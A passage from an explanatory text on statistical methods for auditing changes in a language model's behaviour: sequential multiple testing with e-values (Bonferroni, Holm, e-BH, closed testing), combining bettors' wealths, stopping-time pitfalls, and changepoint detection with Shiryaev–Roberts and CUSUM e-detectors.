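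The FWER stays at or below α even though the thresholds fall along the way. Suppose again that m behaviours are within their limits. All the alarms before the first false one were correct, so there were at most d − m of them, and the threshold was still at least m/α when the first false alarm occurred. The probability that any of the m wealths ever reaches m/α is at most m × α/m, or α. This proof, like Bonferroni's, uses only the union bound, so it holds for any dependence between the scores.

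Holm's method does not speed up the first alarm, which still needs a wealth of d/α. If any alarm blocks the release, the method therefore doesn't help a developer who only needs to decide whether to release the model. It does help a developer who wants a list of everything to repair, and the benefit grows as alarms accumulate, although with ten behaviours the second alarm comes only about 2 per cent sooner than with the Bonferroni correction.

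Bartroff and Song's *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error* (2013) presents a version that can also accept null hypotheses. It adds a lower threshold for each test and limits the probability of accepting any false null hypothesis. In one example, there are three streams of yes/no data, with a null hypothesis of at most 40 per cent "yes" and an alternative of at least 60 per cent. After seven observations in one run, the test statistics are 2.03, 2.03 and 1.22. The thresholds are 1.93, 1.53 and 0.86, so the procedure rejects all three null hypotheses, although the third statistic is below 1.93. In another run, it rejects two null hypotheses after seven observations and accepts the third after ten.

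In Bartroff and Song's simulations, this procedure required smaller samples on average than a sequential Bonferroni test. To use it, an auditor would have to specify a change she is determined to detect, such as a rise of three percentage points when the limit is 1.25. If the true rise is between 1.25 and three points, the procedure does not limit either kind of error.

The auditor can stop collecting data for a stream after reaching a decision about it. In a clinical trial, this can spare patients an expensive or invasive measurement. The saving is smaller in an audit, because the same answer from the model is scored for every behaviour. Dropping a behaviour saves only the work of scoring it, which matters mainly if people do the scoring.

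### Methods for a screening tool

An auditor who wants to limit the FDR can use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/d, and raises an alarm for the behaviours with the k smallest p-values. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) adapts this procedure to sequential data. The adapted procedure keeps the FDR at or below the chosen level if the streams are independent. Under arbitrary dependence, the bound on the FDR is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and is about 2.9 for ten tests.

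A version for e-values, called e-BH, avoids that factor. It finds the largest k for which the k-th largest wealth is at least d/(kα), and raises alarms for the k behaviours with the largest wealths. In the example of five behaviours, the third-largest wealth is 45 and the threshold for k = 3 is about 33, so e-BH raises an alarm for insults as well as for toxicity and compliance. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) notes that e-BH limits the FDR under any dependence and at any stopping time. The auditor has to use the wealths at the time she stops, not their past peaks, because the peak of an e-process is not an e-value.

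### Is Bonferroni too strict for related scores?

Grosso and colleagues call the Bonferroni correction needlessly conservative for correlated tests, and behaviour scores are often correlated. Ten measures of hostility may contain little more information than two or three. If the auditor corrects for ten, the true FWER may be far below 5 per cent, making the test stricter than she intended. The wealth threshold makes it more conservative still, since a single betting test often raises fewer false alarms than its limit allows.

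The waste is small, however, because the number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold. If ten related scores carried the same risk as three independent ones, a threshold of about 60 would be enough, and the ideal test would need about 23 per cent fewer pairs than with a threshold of 200. If the ten scores were identical, it would need 43 per cent fewer. For independent scores, almost nothing could be saved, because the true FWER at a level of 0.005 per score is 4.9 per cent.

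The auditor could find the threshold by simulation, as physicists do when they run their whole analysis on many artificial data sets that contain no signal. She could run all ten tests on many pairs of answer sets from the unchanged baseline model and choose the threshold that only 5 per cent of the runs exceed. To estimate a rate of 5 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point, she would need about 475 runs, each of which would require training ten networks. The threshold would also be valid only up to the number of pairs she had simulated, so she could no longer extend the test at will.

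The simulation has a more serious flaw when the test includes tolerances. The null hypothesis then includes every model whose behaviours have changed by no more than their limits, and a model just within those limits is more likely to set off a false alarm than an unchanged one. A threshold that works for the baseline model could therefore be too low for such a model. The Bonferroni threshold is valid for every model within the limits. Grosso and colleagues also see a use for the correction when a test statistic has a non-standard distribution, as is often the case in machine learning. The wealth earned by a neural network is one such statistic.

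The objection therefore matters little in practice for ten or twenty distinct behaviours. It matters more when the list contains a hundred variants of the same few scores, because the threshold is then 2,000 and the auditor may need more than twice as many pairs as she should. She can avoid most of the extra pairs by choosing one scorer for each behaviour before the test begins.

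## Combining the evidence of parallel tests

Suppose an auditor tests ten behaviours in parallel and three of the tests have reached a wealth of 150. With the Bonferroni correction she raises no alarm, because a test must reach 200 on its own. If she averages all ten wealths instead, she gets at least 45, which is above the threshold of 20 for a single test. She may raise an alarm on this average if it is an e-value.

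### Why the auditor can average wealths but not multiply them

The *global null* is the hypothesis that every behaviour is within its limit. If it is true, each of the d wealths has an expected value of at most 1. Since expected values add up, the expected total is at most d, so the average has an expected value of at most 1 and is therefore an e-value. Vovk and Wang (2019) stress in *E-values* that this holds however the e-values depend on each other. In betting terms, the auditor has divided one unit of money equally among d bettors, and the average is their combined wealth.

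The product of the wealths is not an e-value in general, although multiplying would give larger numbers. Suppose nothing has changed and each bettor's factor in each round is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages 1. If two behaviours have identical scores, both bettors get the same factor every time. The product of their factors is 2.56 or 0.16, which averages 1.36. After ten rounds, the product of their wealths has an expected value of 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.6.

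The product of several e-values is also an e-value if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the ones before it. A bettor's factors from successive rounds of a single test meet the second condition, so she can multiply them. E-values for behaviours scored on the same answers usually meet neither condition, so the auditor has to average them.

She could multiply the wealths if she tested each behaviour on its own prompts, with independent answers. Four wealths of 60, 30, 6 and 1 average 24.25, but their product is 10,800. However, one failed bet can greatly reduce the product. If the last wealth were 0.001 instead of 1, the product would be only 10.8. Vovk and Wang describe a compromise, also valid for independent e-values, that averages the products of all pairs. This average is 406 for the original four wealths and 390 when the last one is 0.001.

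Without independence, no valid formula does much better than the average. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a valid rule that treats all the e-values alike returns more than 1, their average is at least as large. The geometric mean is also valid, but it gives only about 10 for the four wealths. If the rule may treat behaviours differently, Ramdas and Wang (2024) state in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* that only weighted averages are worth considering, possibly with some of the weight on the constant 1.

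### An alarm from the average

When the global null is true, no bettor's expected wealth grows from round to round, so the expected average doesn't grow either. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the average ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the auditor can check the average after every prompt and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, without correcting for the number of behaviours.

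An alarm raised when the average of the d wealths reaches 1/α never comes later than Bonferroni's, which is raised when the largest wealth reaches d/α. Because wealths cannot be negative, their average is at least the largest one divided by d. When the largest reaches d/α, the average is therefore at least 1/α.

Averaging the wealths saves more prompts when more behaviours have changed. In the earlier example, a bettor needed about 1,200 pairs to detect a rise in compliance with dangerous requests when testing ten behaviours. If nothing else has changed, the other nine wealths add almost nothing, and the average saves hardly any prompts. If a second behaviour has changed and its wealth grows at the same pace, each of the two wealths needs to reach only about 100, which takes about 1,050 pairs. If all ten wealths grow at that pace, 680 pairs are enough, as in a single test.

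The auditor can also use weights that add up to 1, as long as she fixes them in advance. With a weight of 0.6 on compliance, a wealth of about 33 for that behaviour is enough by itself for an alarm. The weighted Bonferroni correction gave compliance the same threshold, but here the wealth from the other behaviours also counts towards an alarm.

### One bet spread over several behaviours

Each bettor in an average keeps to her own behaviour. The auditor could instead employ a single bettor who divides each stake among all the behaviours. Her factor is

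1 + λ Σ w_j (φ_j(b_j) − φ_j(b′_j) − ε_j)

where λ is the total stake, between 0 and 1, and the weights w_j are non-negative and add up to 1. She chooses φ_j, λ and the weights before each round, using earlier rounds only. This bet is an extension of the one whose charge depends on the stake, derived here rather than taken from a published paper.

The proof is the same as for one behaviour. Given the past, the expected value of the factor is at most 1 + λ Σ w_j (D_j − ε_j), where D_j is the neural net distance for behaviour j. Under the global null, every D_j is at most ε_j, so no term in the sum is positive and the expected value is at most 1. The factor also stays positive if 2q plus the largest tolerance is below 1. The wealth is therefore an e-process for the global null, and the auditor can raise the alarm when it reaches 1/α.

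This is one test with one wealth and a separate tolerance for each behaviour, although Richter and colleagues concluded that separate tolerances require separate tests. For one-sided limits, the auditor can replace each bracket by b′_j − b_j − δ_j. If the limit on translation applies only to translation prompts, she can give that behaviour a weight of zero on all other prompts.

Spreading the stake across behaviours helps when several have changed, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Suppose the auditor tests two independent behaviours, each with a baseline rate of 30 per cent and a tolerance of 0.02. One or both have risen to 40 per cent, and the two models' answers are independent. The table shows how many pairs a bettor needs at her average pace if she knows the best φ and stake.

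| Method | Both changed | Only one changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | about 600 | about 600 |
| Average of two wealths | about 480 | about 600 |
| Spread bet with equal weights | about 240 | about 2,100 |
| Half the money on the spread bet, a quarter on each behaviour | about 300 | about 710 |

Equal weights are risky because the bettor also loses money on behaviours that have not changed. If only one behaviour in ten had risen to 40 per cent, she would gain 0.06 per unit staked on it and lose 0.02 on each of the other nine. Her average result would be −0.012, so she would do best to stake nothing and would never detect the change. She can avoid this by learning the weights from past rounds, as she learns φ, and moving her money to the behaviours on which she gains. While she is learning, it makes sense to keep part of the money in separate bets, as in the last row. This combination is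 valid because it is also an average of e-values.

Spreading the stake would save less if the two behaviours were insults and toxicity, whose scores tend to rise and fall together, and it would save nothing if the scores were identical. Like separate tests, the spread bet cannot detect a new link between refusals and insults.

### Naming the behaviours that have changed

An alarm from an average or a spread bet shows only that at least one behaviour is beyond its limit. To find out which one, the auditor can use *closed testing*, a method from 1976 that tests groups of behaviours. She concludes that a behaviour is beyond its limit only if the average wealth of every group containing it, from the behaviour alone to the full set, has reached 1/α.

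Take the four wealths again, with α = 0.05, and let them belong to these behaviours:

| Behaviour | Wealth | Lowest average of any group containing it | Group with that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 60 | 22.3 | Compliance, toxicity, translation |
| Refusals | 30 | 12.3 | Refusals, toxicity, translation |
| Toxicity | 6 | 3.5 | Toxicity, translation |
| Translation | 1 | 1 | Translation |

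No behaviour's wealth reaches the Bonferroni threshold of 80, so neither Bonferroni's method nor Holm's rejects any null. The average across all the behaviours is 24.25, which is above the threshold of 20 and so rejects the global null. Closed testing also rejects the null for compliance, because every group of behaviours that contains it averages more than 20. It does not reject the null for refusals, because their wealth could be due to chance if refusals, toxicity and translation were all within their limits.

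To see why the familywise error rate is at most α, consider the group of all behaviours that are within their limits. The auditor names a behaviour only if the average of every group containing it has reached 1/α, so she can name a member of this group by mistake only if the group's own average has reached 1/α. By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most α. She does not need to know which behaviours are in this group.

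The argument also holds when groups reach the threshold at different times. Once a group reaches it, the auditor can treat that group as permanently rejected, so she never has to withdraw an alarm. Hartog and Lei have studied closed testing with e-values for both fixed and sequential data.

Closed testing with averages flags every behaviour that Holm's method flags, at the same time or earlier. Holm's method amounts to the same procedure, but it replaces each group's average wealth with the group's largest wealth divided by the size of the group, which is never larger. Ten behaviours form 1,023 groups, but the auditor can check the current wealths without listing them all. For each behaviour, she starts with its own wealth and adds the others one at a time, from smallest to largest, checking the average at each step.

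The result for one behaviour can depend on weak evidence about another. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which wealths of 36 and 0 raise no alarm at α = 0.05, but if the second wealth rises to 4, the first behaviour is named. A wealth of 4 is far from an alarm by itself, but it raises the average, and a combined wealth of 40 would be rarer than one of 36 if both behaviours were within their limits. In tests with tolerances, the wealth of an unchanged behaviour usually shrinks towards zero, so it no longer helps. If compliance were the only behaviour that had changed, its wealth would still have to come close to 80.

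### The e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule and its improvement

For a screening tool, the auditor may prefer to limit the false discovery rate with the e-Benjamini–Hochberg rule (e-BH) described earlier. With four behaviours, she reports a change only if one wealth is at least 80, two are at least 40, three are at least 26.7 or all four are at least 20. The wealths in the example meet none of these conditions, so she reports no changes.

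The rule keeps the FDR at or below αm/d, where m is the number of behaviours that are within their limits. If the rule names r behaviours, each has a wealth of at least d/(rα), so 1/r is at most α/d times that wealth. Each false alarm adds 1/r to the share of false alarms, so this share is at most α/d times the total wealth of the m behaviours within their limits. The expected value of that total is at most m, which gives the bound on the FDR.

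The proof also shows that e-BH is stricter than necessary. If half the behaviours have changed, the FDR is at most α/2, although the auditor was willing to accept α. In the example, e-BH finds less than closed testing, even though the FDR is normally the more lenient error rate.

Xu and colleagues remove some of this slack by extending closed testing to the FDR. To decide whether to name a list of behaviours, the auditor considers every possible group of behaviours and works out what share of the list would be false alarms if that group, and no other behaviours, were within its limits. She accepts the list only if each group's average wealth is at least that group's share divided by α. One of these groups contains exactly the behaviours that are within their limits, so the actual share of false alarms is at most α times that group's average wealth. The expected value of that average is at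 most 1, so the FDR is at most α.

Their method, *closed e-BH*, reports the longest list that passes. In the example, the list of compliance and refusals passes. A group that contains both must have an average wealth of at least 20, and the lowest average is 24.25. A group that contains only one of them must average at least 10, and the lowest is 12.3. The list would fail if toxicity were added, because toxicity by itself would need a wealth of 6.7 and has only 6.

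Xu and colleagues prove that closed e-BH always flags every behaviour that e-BH flags, and sometimes more. An earlier paper on the method, *Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025), gives an example with wealths of 60, 39 and 11, where closed e-BH flags all three. In this example e-BH flags two behaviours, not one as the paper states, because 39 is above the threshold of 30 for two alarms. A behaviour with a wealth of 11 would not set off an alarm if it were tested alone, but it can be included here because one false alarm would make up only a third of a list of three.

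An auditor should therefore be careful about quoting a single behaviour from such a list. The guarantee covers any list that passes the check, even if she chooses the list after seeing the data. In the example with four behaviours, she may report compliance alone or compliance and refusals together, but not refusals alone. If a change in refusals would block a release, closed e-BH does not provide enough evidence of that change.

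Rules that use only the e-values seem to have little room left for improvement. According to Xu and colleagues, Sun and Wang showed in 2026 that closed e-BH is *admissible*, meaning that no other valid rule always flags at least as many behaviours and sometimes more.

The same approach has since improved the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for p-values, which an auditor might use if she collects a fixed number of answers and tests once. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) compares the two versions on well-known data sets. With 34 hypotheses, discoveries rose from 11 to 12 at the 5 per cent level and from 12 to 15 at the 10 per cent level. With 15 hypotheses, the number did not change at either level. Goeman proves that the new version is valid under the same kind of positive dependence as the original, or a somewhat weaker condition.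 Refusals and compliance may violate that assumption, but the rules for e-values do not need it.

### When one test reveals another's future

All these methods combine the wealths at a time the auditor chooses by looking at every test. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that a wealth can be an e-value whenever the decision to stop depends only on scores from its own test, but fail to be one when the decision also depends on scores from other tests.

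In the counterexample, a bettor stakes half her wealth on heads at each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.5. A second test uses the same tosses one step ahead, so its first result is the coin's second toss. The bettor makes her first bet, looks at the second test, and bets again only if she sees that the next toss will be heads.

| Coin's first toss | Coin's second toss | Rounds played | Wealth when she stops |
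|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 1.50 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | 0.50 |

The four cases are equally likely, so her expected wealth is 1.25, even though the coin is fair. Each test is valid by itself, because the tosses in each look like those of a fair coin. The error comes from using one test to decide when to stop the other.

The Bonferroni correction still holds here because it relies only on the probability that a wealth *ever* reaches its threshold, and information about when to stop cannot raise that probability. But the proofs for averages and e-BH need a bound on the expected wealth at the moment of stopping. Without that bound, e-BH loses its advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and the bound on its FDR rises by the same factor.

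Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules out the problem. Given the current prompt, the answers' scores must not depend on earlier prompts or scores in any of the tests. Scores within a round may still depend on each other in any way. If each round's factor also has an expected value of at most 1 for *every* possible prompt under the null hypothesis, the wealths are valid however the auditor uses the combined results to decide when to stop.

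An ordinary audit does not meet the requirement about every prompt, because its limits apply to the average over all prompts. It is still safe if the auditor draws each prompt at random, independently of earlier rounds, and both models answer it in a new conversation. The prompt is then part of the round's randomness, and earlier scores from any of the tests give no information about the next round. But she should decide whether to stop before she looks at the next prompt, because she may be able to tell from it which way the bet is likely to go.

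The problem in the coin example can also arise when scores arrive at different times. Suppose a classifier scores refusals immediately, while human raters take a day to score toxicity. A refused answer is seldom toxic, so an auditor who uses the latest refusal scores to decide when to stop the toxicity test is using information about toxicity scores that have not yet come in. She can prevent this by waiting for all the scores for a pair before she updates any wealth or decides whether to stop.

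The condition can also fail if a model keeps notes between conversations or answers all the prompts in one conversation, because one answer may then help predict the next. Clearing the memory before each prompt restores the condition, but the auditor then tests the model without the memory it may have when people use it.

Choosing prompts according to earlier results can do more damage. Suppose the current model gives toxic answers to 20 per cent of political prompts, up from 10 per cent, and to 10 per cent of all other prompts, down from 20 per cent. If half the prompts are political, the overall rate is 15 per cent for both models, and the null hypothesis is true. The auditor then notices more refusals on political prompts and decides to send only those. With q = 0.4, a bettor in the exact test who bets on more toxicity now gains 8 per cent per round on average, so her expected wealth is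 multiplied by about 47 over 50 rounds. Even the Bonferroni correction fails here, because her expected wealth grows although the null hypothesis is true.

If the auditor wants to choose prompts as she goes, she can state each limit separately for every category of prompt. The null hypothesis is then that toxicity has stayed within its limit both on political prompts and on the others. As long as she draws prompts at random within a category, every bet is fair or unfavourable under that hypothesis, whichever category she chooses next. This satisfies Wang and colleagues' condition, with the category in place of the prompt.

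### Alarms that disappear when more data arrive

Even when all the wealths are valid, e-BH can withdraw an alarm about one behaviour only because the evidence about another has weakened. Suppose an auditor tests toxicity and refusals at α = 0.05, and their wealths are 30 and 25. Both are above 20, so e-BH flags both. After another batch of prompts, toxicity is still at 30 but refusals have fallen to 15. Toxicity needs a wealth of 40 to be flagged alone, so both alarms disappear.

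Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a researcher should never lose a discovery by collecting more data, and they call a method with this property *carefree*. Applying e-BH to the highest wealth each test has reached so far would be carefree, but those maxima are not e-values, so the procedure can fail to control the false discovery rate.

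Their counterexample has two unchanged behaviours. At α = 0.05, both wealths start at 10 with 10 per cent probability and at 0 otherwise. In each later round, three outcomes are equally likely: both wealths halve, the first doubles and the second halves, or the second doubles and the first halves. Each wealth has an expected value of 1 at all times, but the two tend to peak at different moments, and combining the peaks treats them as if they had happened together. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α, or 5.4 per cent instead of 5. The same example shows that closed e-BH with past peaks and an alarm based on the average of the peaks also fail. The auditor may instead average the wealths in each round and use the peak of that average.

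Tavyrikov and colleagues make past peaks usable by shrinking them with an *adjuster*, a function that turns the highest wealth so far into a new e-process. One adjuster takes the square root of the peak and subtracts 1. They prove that e-BH with adjusted peaks keeps the FDR at or below α, even if the auditor picks the moment when each test's wealth was highest. Since an adjusted peak never falls, further data can only add alarms. Wang and colleagues recommend the same adjustment when one test may reveal another's future results, because an adjusted peak remains valid whatever other information the auditor uses to decide when to stop.

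Adjusting the peaks makes changes much harder to detect. With the square-root adjuster, a wealth has to reach 441 to count as 20, which takes about twice as many pairs as reaching 20. The wealths of 60, 30, 6 and 1, taken as peaks, would shrink to about 6.7, 4.5, 1.4 and 0, and even closed testing would detect no change. Tavyrikov and colleagues also report an appreciable loss of power in simulations with 200 correlated tests and up to 2,000 observations each. In those simulations, e-BH with unadjusted peaks also kept the false discovery rate below α, so the failure in their counterexample may be rare in practice.

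An auditor who wants permanent alarms can avoid this cost by limiting the FWER instead, because closed testing with averages never withdraws an alarm.

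## Watching a stream in which the change can come at any time

The tests described so far compare two models, neither of which changes during the test. But a provider can replace the model behind a service without notice, and an auditor who monitors the service cannot know the day in advance. Suppose she sends a hundred prompts a day to the service and to a stored copy of the baseline model. For weeks the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and then the distribution of the service's scores changes. Statisticians call the time of this change the *changepoint*.

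### How losses before the change delay the alarm

Suppose the service's refusal rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent, with q = 0.4 and independent answers. In the exact test, a bettor with the best stake for this change gains 0.011 in log wealth per pair. If the change was there from the start, her wealth reaches 20 after about 270 pairs. Before the change, the same stake loses her 0.010 in log wealth per pair. If the change comes after 1,000 pairs, she has to win those losses back first, and the alarm comes about 1,200 pairs after the change.

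A tolerance lengthens the delay when the auditor divides each factor by exp(ε), because the bettor's wealth then shrinks even if she stakes nothing. Suppose ε is 0.02 and refusals jump from 30 to 50 per cent. If the change is there from the start, she needs about 140 pairs to raise the alarm. If it comes after 1,000 pairs, her wealth has fallen to about two billionths of its starting value, and she needs about 1,090 more pairs. If it comes after 10,000, she needs about 9,600 more. At a hundred pairs a day, that last case means a wait of about 96 days after 100 days of monitoring.

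The bet whose charge depends on the stake avoids this steady loss, but the bettor learns how much to stake from past pairs, most of which come from before the change. In this example, a bet on more refusals loses 0.02 per unit staked before the change and gains 0.14 afterwards. After 10,000 unchanged pairs, she will therefore start to bet only after about 1,430 changed pairs. Learning the stake only from recent pairs, say the last 500, shortens this wait, and the bet remains valid.

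### A new bettor in every round

The remedy for the lost money is to let a new bettor join every round with one unit of her own. All the bettors make the same bets. Those who joined long ago may be nearly bankrupt when the change comes, but the one who joins at the changepoint still has her full unit.

The *Shiryaev–Roberts statistic* is the total money of all the bettors. The *CUSUM statistic* (short for cumulative sum, because analysts usually add up logarithms) is the money of the richest one. If Sₙ is the betting factor in round n, the auditor can update either statistic from its previous value:

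Shiryaev–Roberts: Mₙ = Sₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

CUSUM: Mₙ = Sₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Both start at 0. In this invented example, the change comes after round 3.

| Round | Factor S | Wealth of one bettor from the start | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 6.42 |
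| 6 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 7.42 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 2.74 | 11.78 |

After round 7, the bettor who started in round 1 has only just recovered her losses, while the one who joined in round 4 has 2.74 units.

Both statistics date from the 1950s and 1960s. In their classical form, the factor is a likelihood ratio, which requires knowing the distributions before and after the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show that any non-negative factor can replace the likelihood ratio if, before the change, its expected value given the past is at most 1. The betting factors from the earlier sections meet this condition for one score or a vector, with or without a tolerance.

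An *e-detector* is a non-negative statistic that starts at 0. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever one stops is at most the expected number of rounds so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector because the bettors have brought in one unit per round and cannot expect to make a profit. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it is an e-detector too.

The auditor needs the stored baseline model to form her pairs. If the provider has withdrawn it, she can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) introduces a framework for this harder case, in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

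### Average run length and detection delay

An e-detector can keep growing when nothing has changed. If every factor were exactly 1, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic would equal the number of rounds and eventually pass any threshold. The usual measure of false alarms is therefore the *average run length* (ARL), the expected time to the first alarm when nothing changes.

If the auditor raises the alarm when an e-detector reaches b, the average run length (ARL) is at least b. When nothing has changed, the e-detector's expected value at the alarm is at most the expected number of pairs observed by then. Its value at the alarm is at least b, so the expected number of pairs is also at least b. With a threshold of 10,000 and a hundred pairs a day, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 days.

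The *detection delay* is the time from the changepoint to the alarm. Its average depends on when the change comes and on what happened before it. Statisticians usually report the worst average delay over all changepoints. They either average over runs with no earlier alarm or, more strictly, assume the least favourable history before the change.

With a threshold of 10,000, the bettor who joins when refusals jump from 30 to 50 per cent needs about 440 pairs if she divides by exp(0.02), and about 290 if she adjusts for the tolerance according to the size of her stake. These figures assume that she knows the best bet, and they are the same whether the change comes on the first day or after three years. Raising the threshold tenfold to 100,000 gives a longer ARL and adds only about 70 pairs to the 290.

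At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend it unless enough is known about the unchanged data to calculate a lower threshold for CUSUM. They applied an e-detector to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, over eight seasons. They took the average margin before the change to be at most −1 and looked for a rise above 1. Beyond that, they assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

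A long ARL does not rule out early false alarms. An alarm rule could toss a coin at the start, raise an alarm at once on heads and wait 20,000 rounds on tails. Its ARL would be about 10,000, although half of all runs would begin with a false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold b cannot behave like this, because the probability of a false alarm in the first t rounds is at most t/b. With a threshold of 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 rounds is at most 1 per cent. He also proves that every alarm rule with the corresponding guarantee for all stopping times is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

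Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, used restarted statistics to monitor two models that predict which American mortgage borrowers will repay early. One model was frozen in 2015, and the other was retrained every January. Xu tested them on 116 months of data from January 2016. The value of a single bet that the scores had become less predictive than a set limit never reached 20 for either model. A rule that restarted every month tested whether the strength of the relationship between scores and early repayment had stayed constant. It signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. The two methods test different hypotheses, so the results do not show how much restarting helped. The restarted rule guaranteed an average of only 20 months before a false alarm, but in simulations with a constant relationship it raised one within the 116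 months in no more than about 4 per cent of runs.

### Why a false alarm is certain

Now suppose the auditor runs one e-detector for each behaviour to find out which behaviours have changed. Each behaviour may have its own changepoint, or none. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) points out that she cannot combine a finite ARL with the usual limits on false alarms.

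If nothing ever changes, a detector with a finite ARL will still eventually raise an alarm. For an auditor who stops at the first alarm, every alarm raised is then false, so the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are both 1. Raising the ARL from 10,000 to a million rounds or applying a Bonferroni correction delays the false alarm but does not prevent it.

She could give up the finite ARL by having the new bettors bring in amounts that add up to no more than 1 over all time, for example 1/(n(n + 1)) in round n, instead of one unit per round. If she also counts the money of bettors who have yet to join, the total is an e-process, so the usual limits on false alarms hold at any stopping time. But a bettor who joins late starts with very little. The table uses the rise in refusals from 30 to 50 per cent, with one behaviour and division by exp(0.02).

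| Unchanged pairs before the change | One bettor, threshold 20 | Shrinking amounts, threshold 20 | Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 170 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 1,090 | 800 | 440 |
| 10,000 | 9,600 | 1,010 | 440 |

The methods in the middle two columns limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent, while Shiryaev–Roberts guarantees only an ARL of 10,000 pairs. With shrinking amounts, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, which may be acceptable for a service that the auditor will monitor for a few months.

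### Error divided by monitoring time

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose keeping the finite ARL and limiting the error relative to the time spent monitoring. Their measure, *error over patience*, is the largest ratio of the error rate when monitoring stops to the expected number of rounds, taken over all stopping rules with a finite expected duration and all possible changepoints.

If this ratio is at most α, the error rate is at most α × B for any stopping rule that lasts B rounds on average. An auditor who accepts an error rate of 0.05 and expects to monitor for 1,000 rounds should therefore set α to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. If she monitors for 2,000 rounds on average at the same level, the bound rises to 0.10. Setting α to 0.00005 also guarantees an ARL of at least 20,000 rounds.

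Their Bonferroni procedure flags a behaviour when its e-detector reaches d/α, which is 200,000 for ten behaviours at α = 0.00005. Each false alarm therefore contributes at least d/α to the sum of the e-detectors for unchanged behaviours, so the number of false alarms is at most α/d times that sum. The expected value of the sum is at most d times the expected monitoring time, so the expected number of false alarms is at most α times the expected monitoring time. The familywise error rate has the same bound because it cannot exceed the expected number of false alarms.

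Their Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies the e-BH rule to the e-detectors. It flags r behaviours if the e-detector for each has reached 200,000/r, and it limits the false discovery rate in the same way. As with combined wealths, each e-detector must remain valid when the auditor uses all the scores to decide when to stop.

In the refusals example, a bettor who pays by the size of her stake needs about 385 pairs to reach 200,000. With only one behaviour to test, the threshold would be 20,000 and she would need about 310 pairs.

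The two procedures differ more once some behaviours have changed. If four of the ten have changed, the Bonferroni procedure still guarantees an expected wait of at least 20,000 rounds before the first false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure guarantees only 4,000, because it limits the proportion of alarms that are false, and the four correct alarms lower that proportion. Both guarantees apply to the behaviours flagged when the auditor stops. If she keeps every behaviour ever flagged, she may collect more false alarms than the bound allows.

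### How the procedures performed in simulations

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. In some streams, the mean rose by 0.5 at observation 101. They set α for an error rate of 5 per cent over at most 400 observations, used Shiryaev–Roberts statistics and ran each setting 4,000 times. For comparison, they ran separate tests that accounted for the monitoring time but not for the number of streams.

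| Procedure | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Average delay in naming 80% of 10 changed streams | Average delay in naming 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg for e-detectors | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni for e-detectors | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| Separate tests | 97% | 61 | 68 |

Separate tests were the fastest but almost always raised a false alarm in at least one stream. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure benefited when more streams changed, because each stream it flagged lowered the threshold for the rest. The Bonferroni procedure did not benefit and took longer to flag 40 streams than 8.

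In another experiment, the choice of stopping time greatly affected the error rate of a CUSUM procedure that Gandy and Lau published in 2013. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at 5 per cent at each fixed time, and in runs with no changes its error rate at observation 400 was 4.7 per cent. When the simulated user stopped at the first alarm instead, 91 per cent of runs ended in a false alarm, compared with 2.7 per cent for either e-detector procedure.

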